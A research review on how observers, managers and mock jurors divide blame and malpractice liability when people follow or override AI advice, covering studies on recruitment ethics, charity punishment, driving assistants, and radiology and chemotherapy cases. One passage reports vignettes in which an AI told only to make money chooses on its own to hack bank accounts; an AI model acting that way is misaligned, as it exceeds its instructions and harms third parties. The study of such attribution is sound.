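Other experiments have found that managers feel more responsible when advice comes from AI than when it comes from people. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments with more than 400 managers. The managers decided whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates to make recruitment more effective. They took more responsibility for possible ethical violations when an algorithm recommended this than when the human resources department did. When there was no ethical problem, the source of the recommendation made no difference.

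Human resources staff are specialists in recruitment, so a manager might assume they had checked that using candidates' private information was acceptable, and could then treat their recommendation as a kind of permission. An algorithm that predicts which candidates will do well gives no such assurance. If this explains the result, the algorithm offers less protection from blame partly because it lacks authority, which also mattered when people in Steffel's research avoided delegating to junior co-workers. A recommendation from an AI system that the company's lawyers had approved might protect managers more.

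*How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes an experiment on marketing decisions that Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński published in 2025. They compared managers who received recommendations directly from AI with managers who received them from human teams using AI tools. The managers working directly with AI felt more responsible and became less willing to make ethically questionable decisions. Since the human teams also used AI, the difference came from having other people involved.

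The ethical difference between the decisions may partly explain why these results differ from those of the smartphone study. Buying a phone that turns out to be unsuitable is an honest mistake, and a computer's suggestion might seem a reasonable excuse for it. Managers can recognise before they act that using private information improperly is wrong, so a recommendation to do it gives them little reason to think it is acceptable, unless it comes from someone they trust to judge that. But the experiments also differed in their participants, advisers and questions, which may also have contributed to the different results.

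### Conversational AI

The AI in Aschauer and colleagues' experiment existed only as a written description, and the website in the smartphone study only turned preferences into a suggestion. Conversational AI, such as a language-model chatbot, can explain its recommendations, answer objections and produce an apology when the recommendations turn out badly. If managers are more willing to blame an AI they feel comfortable with, they may find a chatbot a better scapegoat than a forecasting program. Aschauer and colleagues speculated that this might be true of voice assistants but did not test it.

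However, a chatbot may still be a poor target for blame. It can write an apology, but it has no job or reputation to lose. Its advice also depends on what the user tells it, so a manager who received bad advice might feel at fault for asking the wrong question or leaving out an important fact. Managers in the experiment could not blame themselves in this way because they received a fixed forecast. The National Science Centre's *Bridging the Responsibility Gap* outlines a research project on how managers and AI systems share responsibility, and gives AI's growing autonomy and human-like features as reasons to study the question.

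People who feel less responsible after using a chatbot did not necessarily choose it for cover. They may have used it because it was quick and cheap, and felt relief only as a side effect. An adviser can protect someone from other people's blame only if those people know about the advice, so what users disclose could help reveal their motives. Researchers could let people consult a chatbot privately, randomly give them a good or bad result, and then ask them to explain their decision to a superior. If people mentioned the chatbot more often after a bad result, that would suggest they were using it to share the blame. To find out whether they had consulted it for that purpose, researchers would also need to tell some people before the decision that the superior would learn about any advice, and tell others that the superior never would.

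## How do observers divide blame between a person and an AI adviser?

Following an AI's advice protects a decision-maker only if other people accept it as an excuse. Leib and colleagues tested whether people accept this excuse by letting evaluators pay to punish people who had kept money instead of sharing it with a charity.

The researchers first had 51 people write advice for and against keeping all the money. GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote advice from similar instructions. Another 60 people then read one of these texts, or none, and made their choice with real money at stake. Finally, 633 US adults decided how much to punish each kind of choice. These evaluators knew what the advice recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but did not see the text.

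Suppose a decision-maker keeps all 100 points, worth £4, and an evaluator spends 10 of their own 70 points on punishment. Each point spent takes three from the decision-maker, who loses 30 and ends up with 70, or £2.80. The evaluator keeps 60 points, or £2.40, and the charity gets nothing either way. Evaluators gained nothing by punishing, so their spending is a good sign of real disapproval. The table shows how many points, out of a possible 20, they spent on average to punish someone who had kept the money.

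| Advice the decision-maker had received | All advisers | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | – | – |
| To keep the money (followed) | 4.34 | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| To share the money (overridden) | 6.12 | 6.03 | 6.21 |

The following discount was 5.41 − 4.34 = 1.07 points, and the overriding penalty was 6.12 − 5.41 = 0.71 points. Chance would very rarely produce differences this large (p < 0.001 for each), but they had little effect on the decision-makers' points. People who followed selfish advice lost about 13 of their 100 points, compared with 16 for people who had no advice and 18 for people who overrode advice to share. Following selfish advice therefore removed about a fifth of the punishment. Leaders in Bartling and Fischbacher's game avoided about 70 percent of their punishment by delegating.

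Some evaluators seem to have disliked people ignoring advice, whatever the advice was. On average, evaluators spent 1.92 points punishing people who shared the money without advice, and 2.24 points punishing people who shared it against a human's advice to keep it. Overall, they spent 0.50 points more punishing generous people who ignored advice than generous people who followed it, while the gap for selfish people was 1.78 points. A general preference for people who take advice could explain some of the protection selfish people got from following it, but probably not most of it.

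### Did it matter that the adviser was an AI?

Evaluators punished people almost equally whether a human or an AI had advised them. Leib and colleagues had expected human advice to protect selfish people more, because evaluators could hold a human adviser responsible for it. After selfish advice, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.34 points less punishment with an AI adviser to 0.30 points more. Even if the true difference were 0.30 points more, AI advice would have reduced punishment by about 70 percent as much as human advice did.

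Evaluators probably noticed whether the advice came from a person or an AI. Each of them judged all ten combinations of advice and choice, and before deciding each punishment they had to answer a question about who had written the advice. They had also read that the AI produced text by predicting the next word, much like predictive text on a phone. An AI described this way does not seem able to share guilt, yet its advice reduced punishment as much as a person's did.

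The evaluators did distinguish between human and AI advisers when they divided responsibility. On a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser), they gave an average of 37.8 when a selfish person had followed a human's advice and 35.7 when the person had followed an AI's (p = 0.036). When the person had overridden the advice, the average was about 16 for both. Evaluators may have thought a two-point difference too small to pay for. The responsibility scale also made them consider the adviser, whereas they could punish only the decision-maker. Leib and colleagues treated the responsibility results as exploratory, so the difference needs confirming.

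People distinguish more sharply between humans and AI when the two work together as a team. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 people about a bank's loan team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the story didn't show which member was at fault. When participants judged someone else, they rated the human's responsibility 9 to 14 points higher out of 100 if the teammate was an AI. When they imagined being the human, the increase was 7 to 10 points.

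Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people seeing the AI as less able to act independently. But the experiments didn't include a person working alone, so they show only that observers hold someone more responsible with an AI teammate than with a human one, not whether an AI teammate is worse than none. If a lone loan officer would have scored 80, for example, a score of 65 with an AI teammate would still be an improvement, though a smaller one than a human teammate would bring.

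### Deliberate selfishness and honest mistakes

The main limitation of Leib and colleagues' experiment is that the people being punished had not made a mistake, since they knew exactly how much each option would give to them and to the charity. The advice could tempt or encourage them, but it could not give them any important information about the consequences. By contrast, a magistrate who releases a man before trial doesn't know whether the man will commit a robbery, and a recommendation to release him is some evidence that he won't.

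The reduction in blame could be larger in such cases, because relying on good evidence is a better excuse than giving in to persuasion. The source of the advice could also matter more, since observers would have to consider whether the magistrate had good reason to trust it. The human advisers in the charity experiment were strangers with no special expertise, so evaluators had little reason to trust them more than GPT-4.

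In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching that had right of way. The driver's car had an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and it was either active or inactive. After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible, on a 200-point scale, if the assistant had been active. The type of warning made no difference to these ratings.

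In a follow-up with a warning device that wasn't described as AI, the driver's rating fell by 17 points, which the researchers did not count as statistically significant. But the margins of error for this drop and the 28-point drop with the AI device overlap, so calling the device AI may have given the driver little extra protection. Longin and colleagues compared active assistants with inactive ones, and their results suggest that AI help can reduce blame for an accident. They did not compare drivers who followed a warning with drivers who ignored one, so their experiments don't measure how much following the advice reduces blame.

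### Delegating to a machine

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether people are punished less for a failure if they had delegated the task to a machine. In a laboratory at a German university, 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. Some could delegate to another person in the session, and others to an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in that session.

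The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and the other participant received the bonus only if that answer was correct. That participant could also add up to 40 units (€4) to the payment of the person who had made the choice, or deduct up to 40. The participants who could make these adjustments set the amounts in advance for every possible outcome. On average they gave money even after a failure, so "less punishment" here means a larger gift.

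| How the task failed | Human delegate available | Machine delegate available |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own answer was wrong | +7.29 | +8.53 |
| The delegate's answer was wrong | +8.26 | +12.96 |

Delegating to a machine improved the result by 4.43 units, or about 44 cents (p = 0.041), compared with only 0.97 units for delegating to a person (p = 0.56). Feier and colleagues concluded that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

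The evidence for that comparison is weaker than it looks, because a significant result with machines and a non-significant one with people do not show that the two differ from each other. The two improvements differ by 3.46 units, and a rough calculation from the published p-values gives that difference a p-value of about 0.2. If machines and people protected delegators equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Participants did not seem to expect more protection from machines, since 56 percent delegated to the machine and 46 percent to the person (p = 0.28).

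The pattern is also the reverse of the one in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, where a human deputy protected leaders better than a computerised die did. The deputy had deliberately chosen an unfair split and was an obvious target for punishment. In the puzzle experiment, nobody meant to get the answer wrong, and participants couldn't punish the delegate. Participants may have thought that someone who delegated to a person should have known the risk, but that an algorithm's failure was harder to foresee.

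Neither experiment shows how people would judge someone who took a machine's advice. Unlike a person who delegates the puzzles, a person who takes advice sees the wrong answer before accepting it.

### What makes people blame machines, designers and users?

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 1,153 participants in three studies used a scale from 0 to 6 to rate blame separately for an AI system, its developers and the organisation that used it. In the first study, a company's AI rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's AI decided that Taylor was not an urgent patient. After waiting eight hours, Taylor either received medication from a doctor or died.

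The AI either gave no reason for its decision, gave an ordinary reason such as a lack of experience or pre-existing conditions, or gave a discriminatory one, such as that Taylor was a woman. Giving an ordinary reason made no difference to how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users, although some scholars have argued that AI systems should explain themselves to make it easier to hold people responsible for what the systems do.

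A discriminatory explanation mainly affected how much people blamed the developers. In the two hospital studies, it accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variation in blame for the developers and only 1 to 2 percent for the hospital. The patient's death had more effect on blame for the hospital, accounting for 7 to 8 percent of the variation, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the developers. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it can control. Developers decide how a system reasons, while users decide where to rely on it and therefore how much harm it can do.

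How much participants blamed the AI itself depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Some wrote that the AI had made the decision and was at fault, while others wrote that software cannot be responsible. Neither discrimination nor death had much effect on how much they blamed the AI.

These results apply only indirectly to someone who takes advice. The AI in the stories made the decisions, and the "user" was a company or a hospital, so no individual chose to follow or override anything. The explanations also went to the applicant or patient. Observers might put much more blame on a doctor who reads that an AI gave a patient low priority because the patient is a woman, and follows the rating anyway, than on one who gets no explanation, but the studies did not test this.

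### How observers might reason

Observers could reduce blame for following advice for several reasons, and the reasons lead to different predictions.

| What observers care about | Following advice that led to harm | Overriding advice that would have prevented harm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Less blame if the advice influenced the choice | More blame, because the person acted against the advice's influence |
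| Intention | Less blame for a deliberate wrong, no change for an honest mistake | More blame for a deliberate wrong, no change for an honest mistake |
| Justification | Less blame if the advice deserved trust | More blame unless the person had a good reason to reject it |
| Duty to judge for oneself | No less blame if the person accepted it without thinking, and perhaps more | No extra blame if the person considered the case carefully |

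The causal account extends Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility. In the earlier example, bad advice raised the chance of a harmful choice from 40 to 70 percent. This halved the decision-maker's contribution, which is the remaining increase to 100 percent, from 60 percentage points to 30. If the adviser had argued against the option and lowered its chance to 20 percent, a decision-maker who chose it anyway would have contributed 80 points. On this account, observers would blame a decision-maker less for following bad advice, and more for overriding good advice, than for making the same choice without advice.

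Leib and colleagues based their predictions on intention, but their punishment results fit the causal account equally well. The results fit the justification account less easily, because advice from a stranger or a chatbot to keep money from a charity doesn't make keeping it right. In the driving study, nobody intended a crash, yet the driver's responsibility still fell, so intention can't be the whole explanation.

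Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied who gave the instructions and who carried them out. When a person told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, participants blamed the person more than the AI (87 against 47 out of 100). When the person asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants blamed the AI more (74 against 50). This supports the idea that people put more blame on whoever chose the harmful act.

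But when the AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did, participants still blamed the person much more than the AI (87 versus 57). The researchers suggest that people think an AI has to follow its instructions, while a human can refuse. Someone who follows harmful advice is in the same position, except that advice is even easier to refuse than an instruction.

Because people are free to refuse the advice, they also have a duty to judge for themselves. In the Path Model of Blame, developed by psychologist Bertram Malle and his co-authors, people first ask whether someone caused a harm and whether they meant to. If the harm was unintended, they ask whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. A magistrate who signs whatever the program recommends has the duty and the ability to look at the case, so following the program would be a poor excuse.

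*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this model with 199 mock jurors, who judged accidental harms involving generative AI. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party and divided the fault in percentages. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, but jurors thought one met more of the model's conditions (a duty to prevent the harm and the ability to do so), that party received at least as much of the fault in 84 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled at random. When jurors gave the same answers for both parties, the shares were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent by chance. The model is therefore fairly good at predicting who gets more of the fault, but not how much more.

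However, people may excuse someone whose job gave them little to judge. In Liu and Li's *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), 300 adults in three equal groups read about a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. They rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI had only searched and organised documents, 4.44 when it had made a recommendation that the reviewer could reject, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis and the reviewer had mainly checked for procedural errors. If observers were mainly angry at reviewers for not thinking for themselves, the third rating should have been the highest.

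The three stories changed the reviewer's authority as well as the AI's role, so the ratings may have been lower because the reviewer had less power over the decision. The ratings don't show that a reviewer with full authority could escape responsibility by choosing to check less. Professionals such as doctors have explicit duties to use their own judgment, and jurors may hold them to those duties more strictly.

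A better experiment could test whether observers reduce blame because advice influenced the decision or because it helped justify it. The experimenters would tell some observers that the decision-maker had made up their mind before seeing the advice. If only influence matters, these observers should not reduce the blame. If justification matters, they might still reduce it because an independent source had reached the same conclusion. Varying whether the decision-maker read the case file would test whether observers think people have a duty to judge for themselves.

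### Blame need not be a fixed sum

Blame for a harm doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, so observers can blame an AI more without blaming the person who followed it less. Suppose investigators discover that the company behind the magistrate's program never tested it. Observers might raise the company's blame from 0 to 70 while leaving the magistrate's at 50, because the magistrate could still have read the case file.

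Lima and colleagues compared participants' blame ratings with their written reasons. Participants who emphasised the machine's role blamed the AI about 1.8 points more on a 0-to-6 scale, after the researchers controlled for other factors. They also blamed the developers 0.3 points more, but blamed users about as much as other participants did. Those who rejected blaming machines did not blame users more. Because these results compare different people, they can't show how someone's blame would shift if they changed their mind about the AI.

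Carro and Lagnado's experiments, in which participants rated each party on a separate scale, provide a closer comparison. When an AI told a person only to make money and the person chose to hack bank accounts, participants gave the AI about 26 points of blame and the person 94. When the AI told the person to hack the accounts, the AI's blame rose by about 31 points to 57, but the person's fell by only 7 to 87, so most of the increase in the AI's blame was not matched by a decrease in the person's.

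People in the driving study were also much readier to give an active AI assistant credit for a good result than to hold it responsible for a bad one. After a crash, the assistant gained 47 points of responsibility and the driver lost 28. When the driver avoided a crash, the assistant gained 137 points and the driver lost 43.

Observers can also blame a decision-maker less without blaming anyone else more. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, evaluators could not punish the adviser, but they still punished decision-makers less for following selfish advice. AI advice could therefore protect a decision-maker from some blame even if observers thought it was absurd to blame a machine.

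Still, the blame people assign to one party can depend on the others. Carro and Lagnado found that blame for a person who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28 when the hacking AI was described as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. Adding a negligent developer to the story also reduced blame for the person but hardly changed judgments of the AI. Participants seem to have divided some of the blame among the parties without being asked to.

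US juries often divide fault in percentages that add up to 100, but an AI can't receive a share because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues first let their mock jurors assign fault to the AI, and 36 percent did so in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told them that the AI couldn't be at fault and asked them to divide the total again among the victim, the company that provided the AI and the person who used it.

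Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript each initially assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55 percent. Another divided the AI's share in proportion to the existing shares, which gave the victim 12 percent, the company 47 percent and the user 41 percent. The third assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 percent to the company and 45 percent to the user, which reduced the company's share.

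The user's share rose noticeably in 48 of the 97 judgments in which jurors had blamed the AI. Most of these increases were no larger than a proportional division would produce, but the user received more than a proportional share in 16 of the 95 judgments where the researchers could make that comparison. People who rely on an AI to take the blame may therefore be assigned some of it after all when a court decides who pays.

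## Do jurors treat professionals differently for following or overriding an AI?

When a patient sues a doctor, jurors must decide more than how much they blame the doctor. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that the patient must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the injury by doing so. The duty of care is the obligation to treat patients with reasonable skill and attention, and the standard of care is the level of skill and attention the law demands. Courts traditionally based that level on what other doctors customarily did, but many US states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances.

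AI advice affects the verdict only if jurors treat it as evidence of what a reasonable doctor would have done. A doctor who followed bad advice can argue that any careful colleague would have trusted it, while a patient can argue that a doctor who rejected good advice ignored a warning.

### AI advice against medical custom

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors weigh AI advice against customary treatment. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults, each of whom read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. To choose the dose of a chemotherapy drug, her doctor consulted Oncology-AI, a program that regulators had approved and the hospital used routinely. The program recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard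 dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating meant a lower risk of liability. Tacconelli and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the first study, repeated the experiment in 2023. Their analysis included 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults. The table shows the average ratings.

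| Dose the patient received | What the doctor did with the AI's advice | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Overrode it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Followed it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Overrode it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

Participants in 2020 judged the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave an unusual dose most harshly. More surprisingly, when the advice was nonstandard, they rated rejecting it and giving the usual dose as slightly less reasonable than following it (4.55 against 5.09).

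In the four averages from 2020, agreement with the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points, whether the dose was standard (5.77 − 4.55) or not (5.09 − 3.87). Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether the doctor followed or overrode the AI. So jurors gave the doctor separate credit for each, and agreement with the AI counted for nearly twice as much as giving the standard dose.

The US ratings from 2023 fit the same pattern, but the credit for agreeing with the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points and the credit for the standard dose to 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, and the four ratings did fall in the same order, but the effect of the AI's advice was only about a third as large. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Americans had lost faith in medical AI, because the wording of the question had changed slightly and the researchers excluded almost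 half of the US participants, compared with about a third in 2020. Among German adults, agreeing with the AI added 0.30 points to the rating of a doctor who gave the standard dose and only 0.07 to the rating of one who didn't.

The exclusions could also have affected the first study. Tobia and colleagues dropped 693 people who failed comprehension questions, which left 761 who had read about a doctor following the advice and only 595 who had read about one overriding it. People may have found it harder to keep track of a doctor who disagreed with the program. But the researchers got similar results when they included everyone.

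German courts don't use juries in malpractice cases, and judges rely heavily on independent medical experts they appoint. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore also asked 248 physicians at four German university hospitals to judge the case as experts. The physicians were more lenient than the public overall. Their ratings averaged about 6 for a colleague who followed either kind of advice and 5.79 for one who overrode nonstandard advice, but only 5.31 for one who overrode standard advice. Doctors who override an AI's standard advice therefore can't count on their own profession to be more understanding.

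None of these experiments included a doctor who worked without AI, so they can't separate the discount for following the AI from the penalty for overriding it. The 1.22-point gap is the sum of the two, and the penalty could account for all of it. Tobia and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether a hospital should introduce such a system.

### Cases that never reach a jury

Tobia and colleagues took their scenario from Price, Gerke and Cohen, three legal scholars who argued in 2019 that doctors would be safest using AI to confirm the usual treatment and keeping to that treatment when the AI disagreed. The scholars welcomed the experiment but replied that some of these cases might never reach a jury. If a doctor rejects nonstandard advice and gives what is indisputably the standard treatment, a judge can end the case by ruling that no reasonable juror could find for the patient.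 Participants rated the doctor's decision in that situation the second least reasonable of the four, but in a real court the doctor would probably win without a trial.

Doctors also have a defence if they followed the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession. Even if following AI becomes customary, this rule should for some time protect doctors who keep to older methods.

The reply weakens one of the experiment's main conclusions, because rejecting nonstandard advice may be a good legal defence. Its argument is weaker for a doctor who rejects standard advice, since neither custom nor the program's advice supports that decision. And judges can end a case early only when the standard of care is clear, but the two sides' experts often disagree about what it requires.

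Most malpractice claims end in a settlement, but jurors' views still matter because lawyers consider what a jury would probably decide when they negotiate. A doctor whose decision would look bad to jurors may have to settle for more.

Judges have less scope to end a case early when a radiologist misses something on a scan. Radiologists sometimes miss things without being negligent, and there is no standard dose to compare the decision with. The dispute is about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the abnormality, which is a question for a jury.

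### Missed findings on a scan

A 2025 experiment on such cases, published in *NEJM AI* by Brown University psychologist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues, did include a professional working without AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in one of two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a cancer in the chest of a patient who later died. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

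In some versions the radiologist used no AI, in others an AI also missed the abnormality, and in others the AI found it but the radiologist disagreed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for the 652 people who judged the brain bleed and the 682 who judged the cancer.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Sided against the radiologist: no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
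| Sided against the radiologist: AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Sided against the radiologist: AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Following discount (first row minus second) | 6.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Overriding penalty (third row minus first) | 16.6 points | 13.5 points |

On average, agreeing with a mistaken AI reduced adverse judgments against the radiologist by 4 percentage points, while disagreeing with a correct one increased them by 15. The increase was more than twice as large as the reduction for the brain bleed and about eight times as large for the cancer.

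Chance could easily explain the whole discount. For the brain bleed, the p-value was 0.33 for the difference between an AI that agreed and no AI, and 0.01 for the penalty. If the five groups in each case were about equal in size, each two-case average has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The true discount could then be anywhere from a 12-point reduction to a 4-point increase in adverse judgments, and the true penalty could be anywhere from 7 to 23 points.

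It is less certain that the penalty is larger than the discount. Both calculations use the same no-AI group, so if that group happened to be unusually lenient, the penalty would look too large and the discount too small. By the same rough calculation, if the two were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12 percent of the time. The experiment gives good evidence of a penalty and no good evidence of a discount, but measuring the difference between them would take a larger experiment.

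By these figures, a radiologist who sees nothing on a scan is in about the same legal position as they would be without an AI, provided the AI doesn't flag the scan either. If the AI does flag it, the radiologist has to choose between reporting an abnormality they can't see and risking a much weaker defence.

### Is it the overriding or the abnormality?

The penalty may be partly for missing a visible bleed, and not only for defying the AI. When jurors learn that an AI found the bleed, they also learn that it was visible on the scan, which is fair evidence that a careful radiologist would have seen it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied radiology lawsuits, on a version of this problem that existed before AI. Berlin wrote that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist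 for missing it. This is a form of hindsight bias, because the radiologist had to search the whole image without knowing where to look or whether there was anything to find.

Another version of the lawsuit could separate the two explanations. The radiologist would read the scan without AI, and the patient's lawyers would later run it through a program that found the bleed. Jurors would learn that the bleed was detectable, but the radiologist would not have overridden an AI. If jurors were as harsh as when the radiologist did override one, the AI's evidence that the bleed was detectable would explain the penalty. Radiologists then couldn't escape the penalty by refusing to use AI, because patients' lawyers could use it afterwards.

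By the same reasoning, an AI's failure to find the bleed should help a radiologist who also missed it, since it implies that the bleed was hard to see. Jurors gave the radiologist little credit for this. They may have assumed that the AI was defective, or that hospitals employ radiologists to catch what software misses.

### What jurors know about the AI's accuracy

Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had missed the abnormality, the researchers told them that 1 percent of the scans it calls clear contain an abnormality (its false omission rate). When the AI had found the abnormality, the researchers told them that 50 percent of the scans it flags have nothing wrong with them (its false discovery rate).

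| Share siding against the radiologist | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed it, no error rate given | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it, no error rate given | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

For the brain bleed, the error rates changed the results greatly. Radiologists who had disagreed with the AI did no worse than those who had worked without one (48.8 percent against 56.3, not a statistically significant difference). Radiologists who had agreed with it did much better, and the discount for following the AI grew from 6.3 to 22.3 points. The effects were smaller for the cancer. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggested that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

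Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes. That explains why they forgave a radiologist for rejecting a flag that was as likely to be wrong as right. It explains the other result less naturally, because a 1 percent error rate makes the AI sound extremely accurate.

Both results make sense if jurors consider how much reason the radiologist had to trust the AI. An all-clear that is right 99 times in 100 is good evidence that a scan is clear, while a flag that is wrong half the time gives radiologists little reason to overrule their own reading. This is the justification account from the last section, and it implies that following an AI can protect a professional as long as jurors know the AI is reliable.

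However, an AI can have a 1 percent false omission rate without finding any bleeds. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 scans show a bleed. A program that called every scan clear would miss all 10, so 1 percent of its all-clears would be wrong. To judge whether to trust the AI, jurors would also need to know what share of bleeds it usually finds. The participants heard no expert who could have told them this, but in a real trial the patient's side would have good reason to call one.

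### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Jurors may also care how the radiologist reached a decision. Bernstein and colleagues published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in 2026. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the experiment. They gave 282 people the brain bleed case. In both versions of the case, the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had found no bleeding. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag in view. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag.

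When the radiologist did a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) when the radiologist did two. Chance would very rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.0002). Both radiologists overrode the same correct AI flag and caused the same injury, so jurors don't assign a fixed amount of blame for overriding an AI.

The second radiologist had clearly formed an independent opinion, which suggests that jurors expect professionals to judge for themselves and are more lenient with those who do. But this radiologist had also spent more time on the scan. The experiment can't show whether the independent opinion or the extra time mattered, because no version had a radiologist who looked twice with the flag in view both times. Jurors were not harsher on the radiologist who missed the bleed twice, though they conceivably could have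 been.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the result after two readings was close to the earlier research's result without AI. This suggests that reading first without the AI removes most of the penalty for overriding it. But the comparison is between different groups of people in different experiments, because the second experiment had no version without AI. That experiment also didn't test whether a second reading helps a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

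### Older computer aids

Researchers were studying how jurors react to computer advice well before hospitals used modern AI. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) asked mock jurors about auditors who had failed to detect a problem in a company's accounts. When a decision aid was highly reliable, jurors held auditors who overrode it more responsible than those who had not used it, and held auditors who relied on it when it was wrong less responsible. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference. Both effects therefore depended on the aid's quality, as they did in the brain bleed study more than 20 years later.

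In the second experiment of *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 other undergraduates read about a doctor's error. Participants put less fault on a doctor who had agreed with a computer aid, or had followed it despite disagreeing with it, than on one who had used no aid. They put about as much fault on a doctor who had overridden the aid as on one who had not used it.

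Pezzo and Pezzo's participants assigned the doctor less fault for following the aid, even though they knew the doctor had disagreed with it. A magistrate who follows a program despite private doubts might expect the opposite, that those doubts would be damaging if they became known. The participants may have respected the doctor for putting a second opinion above personal confidence.

The medical students judged the doctor less harshly than the other undergraduates did, but when Pezzo and Pezzo asked them to predict how a layperson would judge the doctor, they accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers. These future doctors therefore had a realistic idea of how much the aid would protect them.

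The most realistic of the older experiments found the least effect on verdicts. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, filmed a malpractice trial about a patient with possible appendicitis and sent it on DVD to potential jurors across the United States. The versions differed in the patient's symptoms, whether the physician operated, and whether the physician had used a diagnostic aid. Jurors mainly cared whether the decision suited the symptoms, and the use of an aid didn't affect whether they thought the physician had met the standard of care. But those who found the physician liable wanted a harsher punishment if the physician had defied the aid rather than followed it.

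*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), an earlier conference summary of the same experiment, reports that the 655 people who returned usable answers were significantly more likely to find a physician liable for ignoring an aid that indicated appendicitis. The published article's abstract does not mention this effect. The finding about punishment is safer to rely on because it appears in both, although it comes from only the 249 jurors who found the physician liable.

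Using a computer aid could also make people think less of a doctor before anything had gone wrong. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments with students, medical students and patients in a clinic's waiting room. In each experiment, participants rated the physician who used no aid highest in diagnostic ability. A doctor who wanted protection in a rare lawsuit would have had to weigh it against the opinion of every patient who saw the aid used. This loss of respect may well be smaller now that medical AI is common.

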